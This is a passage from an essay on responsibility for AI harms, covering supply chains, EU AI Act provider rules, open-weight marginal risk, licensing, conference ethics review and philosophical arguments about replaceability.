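*Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model before a user types anything. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions without knowing what the others added. If the model then treats some users unfairly, each company can honestly say that its own instructions looked harmless.

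*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives more reasons why a warning may never reach the person who needs it. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential for commercial reasons or fail to notice that it has created one. Sometimes the risk arises only when two suppliers' products interact. The paper's remedy is similar to the grading of responsibility by power and knowledge discussed earlier, but it also considers how much each party contributed.

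That proposal works fairly well for the deepfake, because it puts the host far above the dataset's compilers. It works less well when nobody has a record of who supplied what. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented few of the relationships between organisations. With open weights there may be no relationship to document, since the developer of Flux has no contract with someone who downloads a copy of a copy.

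The accountability horizon is a weaker excuse than it might seem. The host in the deepfake case could see the victim's name on its own website. It failed to act on what it knew, and better records elsewhere in the chain would not have changed that.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the party that develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider, in two main ways.

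The first concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The new provider's duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, cover only the modification.

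The maker of a deepfake add-on would fall far below this threshold. A good consumer graphics card performs perhaps 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 15 minutes of training uses at most 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a modifier has added, but it poorly predicts how much harm the modification can do to one person.

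The second way depends on use, not computing power. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, puts their own name on one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk. Once these rules apply, the start-up that fine-tuned a free image model to detect skin cancer would be the provider of the product, however little training it did. It could not pass that role to the company that released the model.

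This second rule seems to assign the duty correctly, because the start-up chose the medical purpose and could test for it. But the rule is designed for businesses with products. A law that directly bans making or sharing sexual images is more useful against someone who makes them at home, because it applies regardless of who counts as a provider.

### The case for openness

People who favour open weights argue that releasing a model's weights lets outsiders check it, keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, and helps reach users whom those companies ignore. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, gives good examples of such users. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can use a model on a phone without a signal to diagnose a diseased cassava leaf.

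Competition from open models has probably lowered prices. The cost of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in three years, and Mozilla credits open models with much of the fall, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Better chips and more efficient methods must also have contributed. An organisation that runs its own model can also keep its data private and need not worry that a supplier will withdraw the model. But it must handle the security, updates and legal compliance that a supplier would otherwise provide.

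Researchers can examine the inside of an open model in ways that an API doesn't allow, which is a strong argument for releasing weights. That argument has weakened because fewer developers now disclose what they trained on.

### Marginal risk

None of these benefits would justify a release that did enormous harm, so the two sides need a way to measure harm. Defenders of openness usually propose marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a web search gives the same explanation.

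Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing the risk from open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a specific threat, works out how much of it exists without open models and how well current defences cope, then asks how much risk the models add (the marginal risk) and how hard it would be to defend against. In a preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws but considerable for sexual deepfakes. People could already fake such pictures with Photoshop, but each one took skill and time. Someone without that skill or time can now produce thousands using a downloaded add-on for an open image model.

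The judgement about software flaws needs redoing because models have improved so much. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February on 70 cyber tasks. An assessor also has to decide whether to count closed models among the "existing tools". Closed models should count for less than their abilities suggest, because the company running one can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

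Flux is a useful test of whether a new model adds risk when anyone can already make deepfakes with an older one, in this case Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues found that the number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in the month Flux came out. If Flux had added nothing, uploads should have continued much as before. The timing isn't proof, because Civitai was growing anyway and some makers may have duplicated their old models for the new system, but it makes it hard to claim that Flux added no risk at all.

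Critics reply that small additions accumulate. Suppose fifteen developers release image models one after another, and each release makes abuse 5% more common. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, and no assessment of a single release would show an increase above 5%. But together the releases more than double abuse, since 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.1.

An assessor could avoid this by comparing every release with the tools of a fixed date, say the end of 2021. But the fifteenth developer would then have to answer for the fourteen before it, even though keeping its own model private would prevent only the last 5%. I think the fixed date is better for deciding what developers as a group should allow, and the moving comparison for deciding how much to blame one of them. Developers could use the fixed date to agree on a limit for everybody's releases, but they would need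 some way to make the fifteenth developer keep to it.

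## Tests of codes of ethics and conference rules in a field without licences

Medicine and civil engineering hold practitioners to shared limits by licensing them. A licensing board decides who may enter the profession, sets standards for practitioners' work, investigates complaints and can exclude people by withdrawing their licences. To qualify, American civil engineers sit a nine-hour, closed-book exam of 80 questions, according to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the exam, surveys working engineers about what competent practice requires, and generally revises the exam every five to seven years.

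### Why computing rejected licences

Texas tried to extend this system to software. Since 1937 it had allowed only licensed engineers to call themselves engineers professionally, and in June 1998 its engineering board added software engineering to the specialities it licensed, according to *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The governing council of the ACM, the largest society for computing professionals, opposed the idea. In a May 1999 motion printed in the magazine, the council called licensing premature and said it would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. The ACM also decided to withdraw from any activity that seemed to condone licensing, according to *Not Now, Not Like This* in the same magazine.

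Some opponents thought that a lenient licence would create a false sense of security, while a strict one would put most programmers out of work. One supporter described the plans as satisfactory to everyone involved, but acknowledged in Communications of the ACM that the profession still had to identify the body of knowledge a software engineer should have.

Hardly anyone then wanted the licence. Critics at Rice University in Houston wrote in Communications of the ACM that no student had asked them about it in four years and that it was "basically invisible" in the Texas software industry. The Texas board and three engineering societies developed a national exam, which was introduced in 2013, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and NCEES discontinued it after April 2019. Programmers could work without a licence, so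 the low turnout reflects little demand for an optional qualification and doesn't show that a compulsory one would have failed.

### Whether to license AI developers

Suppose an engineer at a frontier laboratory has to test whether a new model can break into computer networks, and her manager tells her to skip the test to meet a launch date. She can refuse, but the manager can assign the launch to a colleague. If both engineers needed a licence and could lose it for skipping the test, the colleague would have the same reason to refuse. This is probably the best argument for licensing AI developers. Licensing would also give the field the register of members it lacks.

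One argument against licensing is that machine learning changes too quickly for exams to keep up. If exams were revised as slowly as they are in civil engineering, one written just before the 2017 transformer paper could still have been in use when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Engineers also broadly agree on what makes a bridge safe, but there is no comparable standard for a general AI model. It is also hard to decide who would need a licence. A law covering everyone who trains a model would apply to students doing coursework, while one covering only large models would miss the people who make deepfake add-ons. Established companies might also press for entry rules that keep competitors out.

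A narrower scheme would avoid some of these problems. Civil engineering firms employ many people without licences, but a licensed engineer typically has to approve the plans for a bridge. A law could similarly require a licensed person to approve each release by a frontier laboratory. It would cover only a few companies and exempt students and hobbyists. The licensed person would still need a standard to judge by and protection from an employer who wanted a different decision.

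### What societies and conferences can do

Computing has no licences, so it relies on bodies that people can ignore. ACM requires every member to commit to its code of ethics, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also has a code, but nobody has to join either society to work in AI. NeurIPS has power over anyone who wants to publish there, whether or not they belong to either society.

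| Body | Whom it can penalise | Strongest penalties | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing board | Every doctor it licenses | Loss of the licence | Work outside medicine |
| ACM or IEEE | Members | Expulsion | Any job in computing |
| NeurIPS | Authors and reviewers | Revoking a paper, sanctions at future meetings, reports to employers and other conferences | Post preprints, build models and sell them |

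### An experiment with the ACM code

A code with weak penalties could still be useful if reading it improved people's decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 situations and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one situation, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

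The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Among professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

Knowing a real case may help more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But the researchers didn't choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

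The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may be more virtuous than what they do under a deadline. The control group had also just heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the comparison shows only what the code added to that message. With only 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 27 percentage points or more, assuming answers are split roughly evenly. In the situation about collecting user data, for example, 56% of all participants who saw the code picked a particular option, compared with 42% of those who didn't see it. The study was too small to tell whether this was a real effect or chance, which often produces a gap like this in at least one of 11 situations.

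Several earlier studies in other professions found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. Reading the ACM code once now seems unlikely to have a large effect, but it could still have a small one.

### From impact statements to ethics flags

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write about the broader impact of their own work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. Authors had little to gain from being frank, since describing in detail how a method could hurt people might put reviewers off. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes the same problem in grant applications, where funders mostly ask about public benefit and so give applicants little incentive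 to mention harm.

An author can also describe a danger well without changing the research, so conferences began to let reviewers raise ethical concerns. NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, accepted several papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. At ICLR, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, about 5.6% of that year's total.

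Nishi and colleagues examined whether these flags change research. They searched for later public versions of 1,857 flagged ICLR papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. Titles and co-authors often change, so the team read each likely match and kept 446. They then compared the two versions of each paper to see what the authors had done about the concern.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
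|---|---|---|
| None that addressed the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 papers included real improvements, such as removing details that identified people, adding safety tests or asking participants for consent. In the other 370, the authors left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. The team also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected.

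These results are discouraging, but the 17% is uncertain because the team found no later version of 1,411 papers. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would count as a success. If all 1,411 papers were abandoned for that reason, the flags would have changed or stopped about 80% of the 1,857 projects. The figure would be 4% if none of the 1,411 had changed at all, though neither extreme is plausible.

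Some flags may also have been mistaken, and in six of the 25 histories the authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. The study does not compare these flags with technical criticism, which authors may ignore just as often. Only three of 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, and one of them called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

### Review before the money arrives

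By the time a reviewer flags a finished paper, the researchers have collected their data and run most of their experiments. American universities already have institutional review boards, but these protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. In 2020 Stanford University therefore created the Ethics and Society Review to assess projects earlier, starting with a programme of AI grants. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and at least two academics from different fields respond. The programme releases no money until the review is complete.

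Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report on the first year. The panel read 41 proposals, asked 16 of the teams for further changes or answers, and eventually supported all 41. One team wanted to measure stress at work with a sensor that an oppressive employer could use to monitor its staff. At first the researchers promised only to take privacy seriously. After talking to the panel, they agreed to explain in every paper how their design protected privacy and why that mattered. Other researchers might adopt this practice, but the promise doesn't bind a company that copies the sensor.

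Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. With so few answers, the true share could be between about 37% and 77%. If everyone who didn't reply had felt no influence, the share across all 35 projects would be just under 40%. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants had applied to this programme because it included the review.

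The Stanford researchers were describing their own behaviour, whereas Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, so comparing this 58% with the 17% from ICLR doesn't show that early review works better. The better argument for early review is that a team can easily change its data or design while both are still plans.

By November 2024 the Stanford panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The panel noted a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of projects. One team planned software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. When the panel asked for stronger safeguards, the researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. The panel then began developing its own guidance on misuse in biomedicine.

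### The rules in force in 2026

The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook is fairly demanding. The conference refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal and prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. Researchers should not use surveillance to predict people's race or sexuality. They should release models at high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and follow the owner's disclosure procedure if they find a security flaw.

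The conference enforces this code gently. Reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper, and an ethics committee then comments on it. Ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to a question on the ethics and reproducibility checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harm. Authors therefore have a better reason to be honest than they had in 2020, but a paper that admits to a serious danger can still be accepted.

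### A rule that NeurIPS enforced

In a June 2026 newsletter, NeurIPS asked for volunteers to review papers for ethics. It also announced that the chairs of its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view, were rejecting 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking the track's authorship rule. That rule allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The looser rule for the main track lets authors write with any tool if they take responsibility for the result.

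The chairs described their method in a NeurIPS blog post of 2 June. They used Pangram, a commercial program that splits a paper into passages and estimates how likely each is to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of passages the program flags. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%. The chairs worried that a little AI text could get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words, and the share fell to 12.7%.

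The chairs rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had an author with several sole-authored submissions or another rejected paper. They also rejected 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and the chairs gave their authors until 15 June to prove that they had followed the rule, for example with a version history showing that they had developed the ideas before using AI.

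The program seems to make few false accusations. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predates ChatGPT scored even 50% with the longer passages. But the chairs tested different kinds of AI use on only ten short texts. Three of ten ChatGPT-written papers scored below 90% with the shorter passages, so some offenders would escape the strictest threshold. Using other rejections is also questionable, because a co-author's conduct on another paper is weak evidence of who wrote this one.

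The chairs showed that a conference can enforce a rule even when almost a fifth of authors seem to have broken it. The next round of submissions will make it clearer whether enforcement changes how people write.

### Why authorship is easier to police than danger

One reason is that a breach of the authorship rule leaves evidence in the paper that software can look for and score. A reviewer judging danger has to predict what strangers will do with a method, and sensible reviewers can disagree. In most of the review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern.

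The harms also fall on different people. Machine-written papers use up reviewers' time, which was one of the chairs' main reasons for the rule. When research helps a stalker or a burglar, most victims are outside the field and have no say in its rules. A chair who rejects a paper as dangerous may also be condemning work that many colleagues do and that sponsors pay for.

However, uncertainty and disagreement are weaker excuses than they seem, because the chairs enforced the authorship rule despite both. They admitted that its terms were ambiguous and that researchers disagreed about AI use, but they still made authors prove their case when the evidence was strong but not decisive.

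Conferences could treat danger similarly by requiring precautions that leave a record. For example, a conference could ask the imagined university group that published a benchmark of 500 programs with hidden security flaws to show that it had warned the programs' makers before submitting. Checking whether the group sent a warning is much easier for a chair than predicting a break-in.

### What a rejection achieves after a preprint

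Suppose researchers post a preprint with working code that stops open models from refusing harmful requests, and submit the paper to NeurIPS the same week, as the conference allows. Months later the chairs reject the paper as dangerous, but by then thousands of people may have downloaded the code. The researchers can also submit the paper to another conference, where the reviewers may never learn of the objection. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit. That would make the objection harder to escape, but people who had already downloaded the code would still have it.

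Rejected authors still lose a publication, an audience and some help in getting a job. A doctoral student who expected this might choose another topic, so a conference could discourage work even though it can't suppress it. None of these studies measured that effect.

Machine learning therefore has some points of control, but none as strong as a doctor's licence. A conference controls academic credit, but only after the work is finished. A funder can act earlier by withholding money that academics need, as the US National Institutes of Health did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. But a frontier laboratory needs neither a conference's approval nor a university grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to their own resource decisions, such as whether to give a project new staff. A project team would then have to pass the review, but the company's executives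 could abolish it if it delayed a product.

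## Testimony and argument: "someone else would do it"

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He feared that people would misuse it and found it hard to see how anyone could stop them. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." When people asked why he worked on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that Hinton no longer says that.

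Hinton's excuse depends on a factual claim, that someone else would have done the work, and an unstated moral one, that this reduces his responsibility. He called it an excuse himself, which suggests that he wasn't fully convinced.

### Whose job practitioners think it is

In interviews, people who build AI often give a different excuse, that preventing harm is somebody else's job. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, government and universities. All of them thought ethics mattered, but they passed much of the responsibility to lawmakers, employers and clients, who set the aims, or to users and the machines. One said that an organisation using data asks first whether something is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think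 about". Another called their company highly ethical but couldn't remember what its motto stood for. The interviewees did accept some responsibility for technical choices, which their clients rarely understood.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people from companies, universities and open-source projects. Those furthest from the final product were the most likely to call their work neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment that a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who had built a machine-translation demo thought bias was a matter for the client who deployed it. Another, whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers, was glad programme managers dealt with the customers for him.

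Academics can separate their work from its effects in a similar way. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick interviewed 18 researchers about AI and public health in Britain and Canada, and found that the interviewees treated the ethics of their research as separate from its impact on society.

These samples are small, and people who agree to talk about ethics may differ from their colleagues. Orr and Davis give no response rate. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so a response rate would mean little. The interviews are good evidence of how people explain themselves, but not of how common each explanation is.

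"It's somebody else's job" can also be a bad excuse when nobody else would do the work. The translation engineer expected the next engineer to know about bias, but he may have been the person who could have measured it most easily.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports survey answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, about 15% of those invited. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers evidently continue to work in a field that they think could end in disaster, though people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. These answers concern the size of the danger and don't establish who should be held responsible for it.

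*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and the responsibility of different parties for addressing them. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on those who govern it, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. MIT's *Delphi findings* gives separate ratings for each risk, so readers can compare who the experts hold responsible for, say, cyberattacks and false information.

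This evidence concerns forward-looking responsibility, not blame. A panel of experts isn't a random sample of the field, and a Delphi study encourages agreement by design. The panel also ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe sources of harm, and competition makes "someone else would do it" believable.

### The argument in premises

Suppose Maya, an engineer, has to build a tool that helps a language model find security flaws in hospital networks. Her company will sell it to anyone, and she expects it to do more harm than good. She builds it anyway and reasons as follows:

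1. If I refuse, a colleague will build the same tool at about the same time.
2. So my building it makes no difference to whether criminals attack hospitals.
3. I am responsible for a harm only if what I did made a difference to it.
4. So I am not responsible for the attacks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The critic can deny that the colleague would do the same work as soon and as well, or that responsibility requires making a difference.

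If Maya is right that she makes no difference, she also can't take credit when hospitals use the tool to repair their networks. Her colleague could make the same argument by saying that Maya would have built the tool, so the argument would excuse everyone who was willing to build it.

In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) describes hearing a friendlier version of this argument. He designs software and wanted to build reading tools with language models, but worried about speeding up AI. Somebody told him, "you're just not that important", because the field was moving too fast for anyone to notice his contribution. He thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but young designers look up to him and start-ups copy his work, which attracts investors who may not share his scruples. People who call themselves replaceable tend to leave out such indirect effects.

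Matuschak also considered the rule of building AI tools that seem beneficial and low-risk, and asked what would happen if everyone followed it. He expected people to lose jobs at an unprecedented rate. But a rule against inventing anything that displaces jobs would have forbidden the steam engine. The answer depends on how one words the rule, so the test is more useful for prompting thought than for proving that somebody did wrong.

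### Small contributions and unnecessary ones

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers lose as much food as before, but now no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any villager.

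Glover thought it absurd to call the second raid innocent. He proposed that we count a contribution too small to notice as its fraction of the whole harm. On this view, if a thousand researchers each slightly improve a system for tracking protesters, each is responsible for part of the harm.

That principle doesn't defeat Maya's argument, though, because her contribution was large and she claims that it was replaceable. Glover accepted that side effects matter in such cases. For example, a refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking part once may make it easier to do so again.

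Derek Parfit discussed unnecessary contributions in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one example, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. This is overdetermination, where each of several contributions is enough to cause the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. Neither killer made a difference, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody.

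He limited the set to the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, both belong to the group, but a speech researcher who had nothing to do with either model does not. This avoids holding the whole field responsible just because everyone in it had some remote connection to the harm.

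Maya's case is harder because her colleague never built anything. If Maya had refused, the colleague would have built the tool instead, so the people who did build it couldn't have prevented the harm by refusing. Parfit's principle applies only if we treat the colleague's willingness as part of what went wrong.

Parfit also thought that replaceability sometimes matters a great deal. In another of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. You could join three others, or you could go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place at the mine. Dividing the credit equally would give you 25 lives for joining and ten for leaving. But the miners will survive either way, so you should go and save the ten. A safety researcher could reasonably use this argument to leave a popular project for a neglected one. It doesn't show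 that she may do harm that someone else would otherwise do, because nobody in the mining case suffers from your choice.

### George the chemist and taking part

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George declines, the job will go to a chemist who has no such objection and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

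If only outcomes count, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just another preference to count. A person can't keep giving up the commitments he has built his life around whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome. George therefore has a reason to refuse, on Williams's view, even if somebody worse takes the job.

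His objection does less to show that a willing chemist is responsible for the weapons, because a chemist who has always wanted to develop them acts with complete integrity. George's integrity also does not help the people whom the more zealous chemist's weapons may kill.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) deals more directly with the willing participant. Kutz argues that people are accountable for a harm they do together when each intentionally takes part, regardless of how much difference each one makes. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved thousands of airmen. The fires would have destroyed much of the city even if any one crew had stayed behind, but every crew knew it was helping to bomb Dresden.

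Maya is accountable on Kutz's view, because she and her colleagues intend to make and sell the tool together. His principle is much harder to apply to machine learning as a whole. A theorist who posts a preprint about optimisation isn't trying to help make the product Maya's company sells, and may never have heard of it. Intentional participation is therefore a good basis for holding the staff of a frontier laboratory responsible, but a weak one for holding the field responsible.

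### A careful person in a careless person's place

George's colleague had a better argument than Maya's. He claimed that George would make a good difference, rather than no difference, because George would do the job with less enthusiasm than his rival. Someone worried about AI could likewise join a frontier laboratory to keep a more reckless applicant out.

This works only if the careful person stays careful once employed and has enough influence for it to matter. The reckless applicant must also not take an equally powerful job at another company, and the careful person must have nothing more useful to do elsewhere. A safety researcher who can delay a launch might meet these conditions, but an engineer who follows the same instructions as everybody else probably won't.

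In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was moving from a grant-making organisation to a frontier laboratory. He gives technology like Anthropic's a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, better medicine and economic growth don't justify that risk, and the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is the possibility that somebody else will do so anyway. He doesn't make the similar claim about his own job, that he would displace a less careful applicant.

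Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation from a position of authority. He hoped to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He argues that one person's work there could still do good even if the company as a whole did harm.

He also acknowledges several weaknesses in his case. Anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic has to consider what its staff would be doing instead. Somebody who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. And he warns that some people who say others will build superintelligence anyway simply want to be part of the action.

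A critic could object that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to race although all would be better off if they all stopped. If so, perhaps Anthropic should stop, since that is what it wants every company to do. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to continue and would not stop just because Anthropic did. This reply depends on judging competitors correctly, and their staff may be saying the same about Anthropic. Carlsmith supports enforced international restraint, which would remove the dilemma, and thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out alone.

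On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that a person who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't own shares that would lose value if they judged it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected their own decisions, and another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering.

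A conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to distrust anyone's belief that they are more careful than their replacement would be, though it doesn't refute his argument. Readers also asked what would make it right for Anthropic to leave the race. Without an answer, a company can use "others would build it anyway" to justify every new model, however dangerous. The choice between joining and staying out also leaves out working against the company, for example by campaigning for a treaty.

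### Putting a number on responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in 2004. Take an act that helped cause an outcome, and let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. The degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

Suppose eleven people vote on whether to release a model. If the vote is 11–0, five of the others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each majority voter's choice was decisive, so each of them has a responsibility of 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so one person can be fully responsible without reducing anyone else's responsibility.

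Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows whose. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have zero. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10 because, as far as he knew, that was the chance that his shot would kill.

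Five companies that release equally dangerous models at the same time would each have a responsibility of 1/5. Maya's would be 1, because her colleague was only standing by. Leaving the colleague out doesn't require changing anything that actually happened, so it doesn't increase k. On this measure, a person's responsibility is reduced only by others who actually contribute, not by those who would have.

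Naumov and Tao (2025) use a stricter definition in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, counting someone as responsible only if they had a way to prevent the outcome whatever anyone else did. They give the example of a dean who lets a three-member committee settle an unpopular question by majority vote. No member could guarantee either result alone, so none is individually responsible, but the dean is, because the dean could have made the decision. Under this definition, Maya is not responsible if her colleague was free to build the tool, but a manager with the power to cancel it is.

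A responsibility gap exists when nobody had the power to prevent the outcome. Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone knows what has happened so far, a decision procedure avoids gaps only if, however events unfold, some person at some point can settle the result either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". A regulator that could approve or forbid every release would have that power. Machine learning has no such body, so everyone in the field can often say that they could not have prevented the outcome.

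*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that a responsibility gap can arise with only two decision-makers. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a condemned prisoner. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under a definition that requires the power to prevent the outcome alone. Two companies that can each release the same dangerous model are in the same position, because both have to hold back to prevent its release.

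But the order of decisions can matter. If one company has already made a credible promise not to release the model, the other can prevent the release by holding back too, so it has no excuse and is fully responsible if it releases the model. The promise has to last, since a company that holds back in March can still release the model in June.

It is hard to accept a definition of responsibility by which two people who refuse to save an innocent prisoner are both free of it. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses two snipers who shoot a victim through the heart at the same instant, and considers each clearly responsible. In his account, people should first make the bad outcome as unlikely as they can and then, where possible, minimise the chance of causing it themselves.

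This ordering gives different answers for George and Maya. Maya should refuse even if her refusal would leave the danger to hospitals unchanged, because by refusing she avoids causing the harm. But if George could make the use of chemical weapons less likely by taking the job, that would outweigh his reason to stay out of it. Applying the ordering still requires an honest estimate of whether he would reduce the danger, and a formula can't supply one.

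### How much one refusal changes

Most people who say that someone else would do it probably don't mean on the same day, so being replaceable reduces the difference a refusal makes but doesn't eliminate it. If Maya's refusal delays the tool by 30 days, and the tool would cause harm at a steady rate, she prevents 30/365 of a year's harm, or about 8%. For a tool that enables 1,000 burglaries a year, that is about 82 burglaries.

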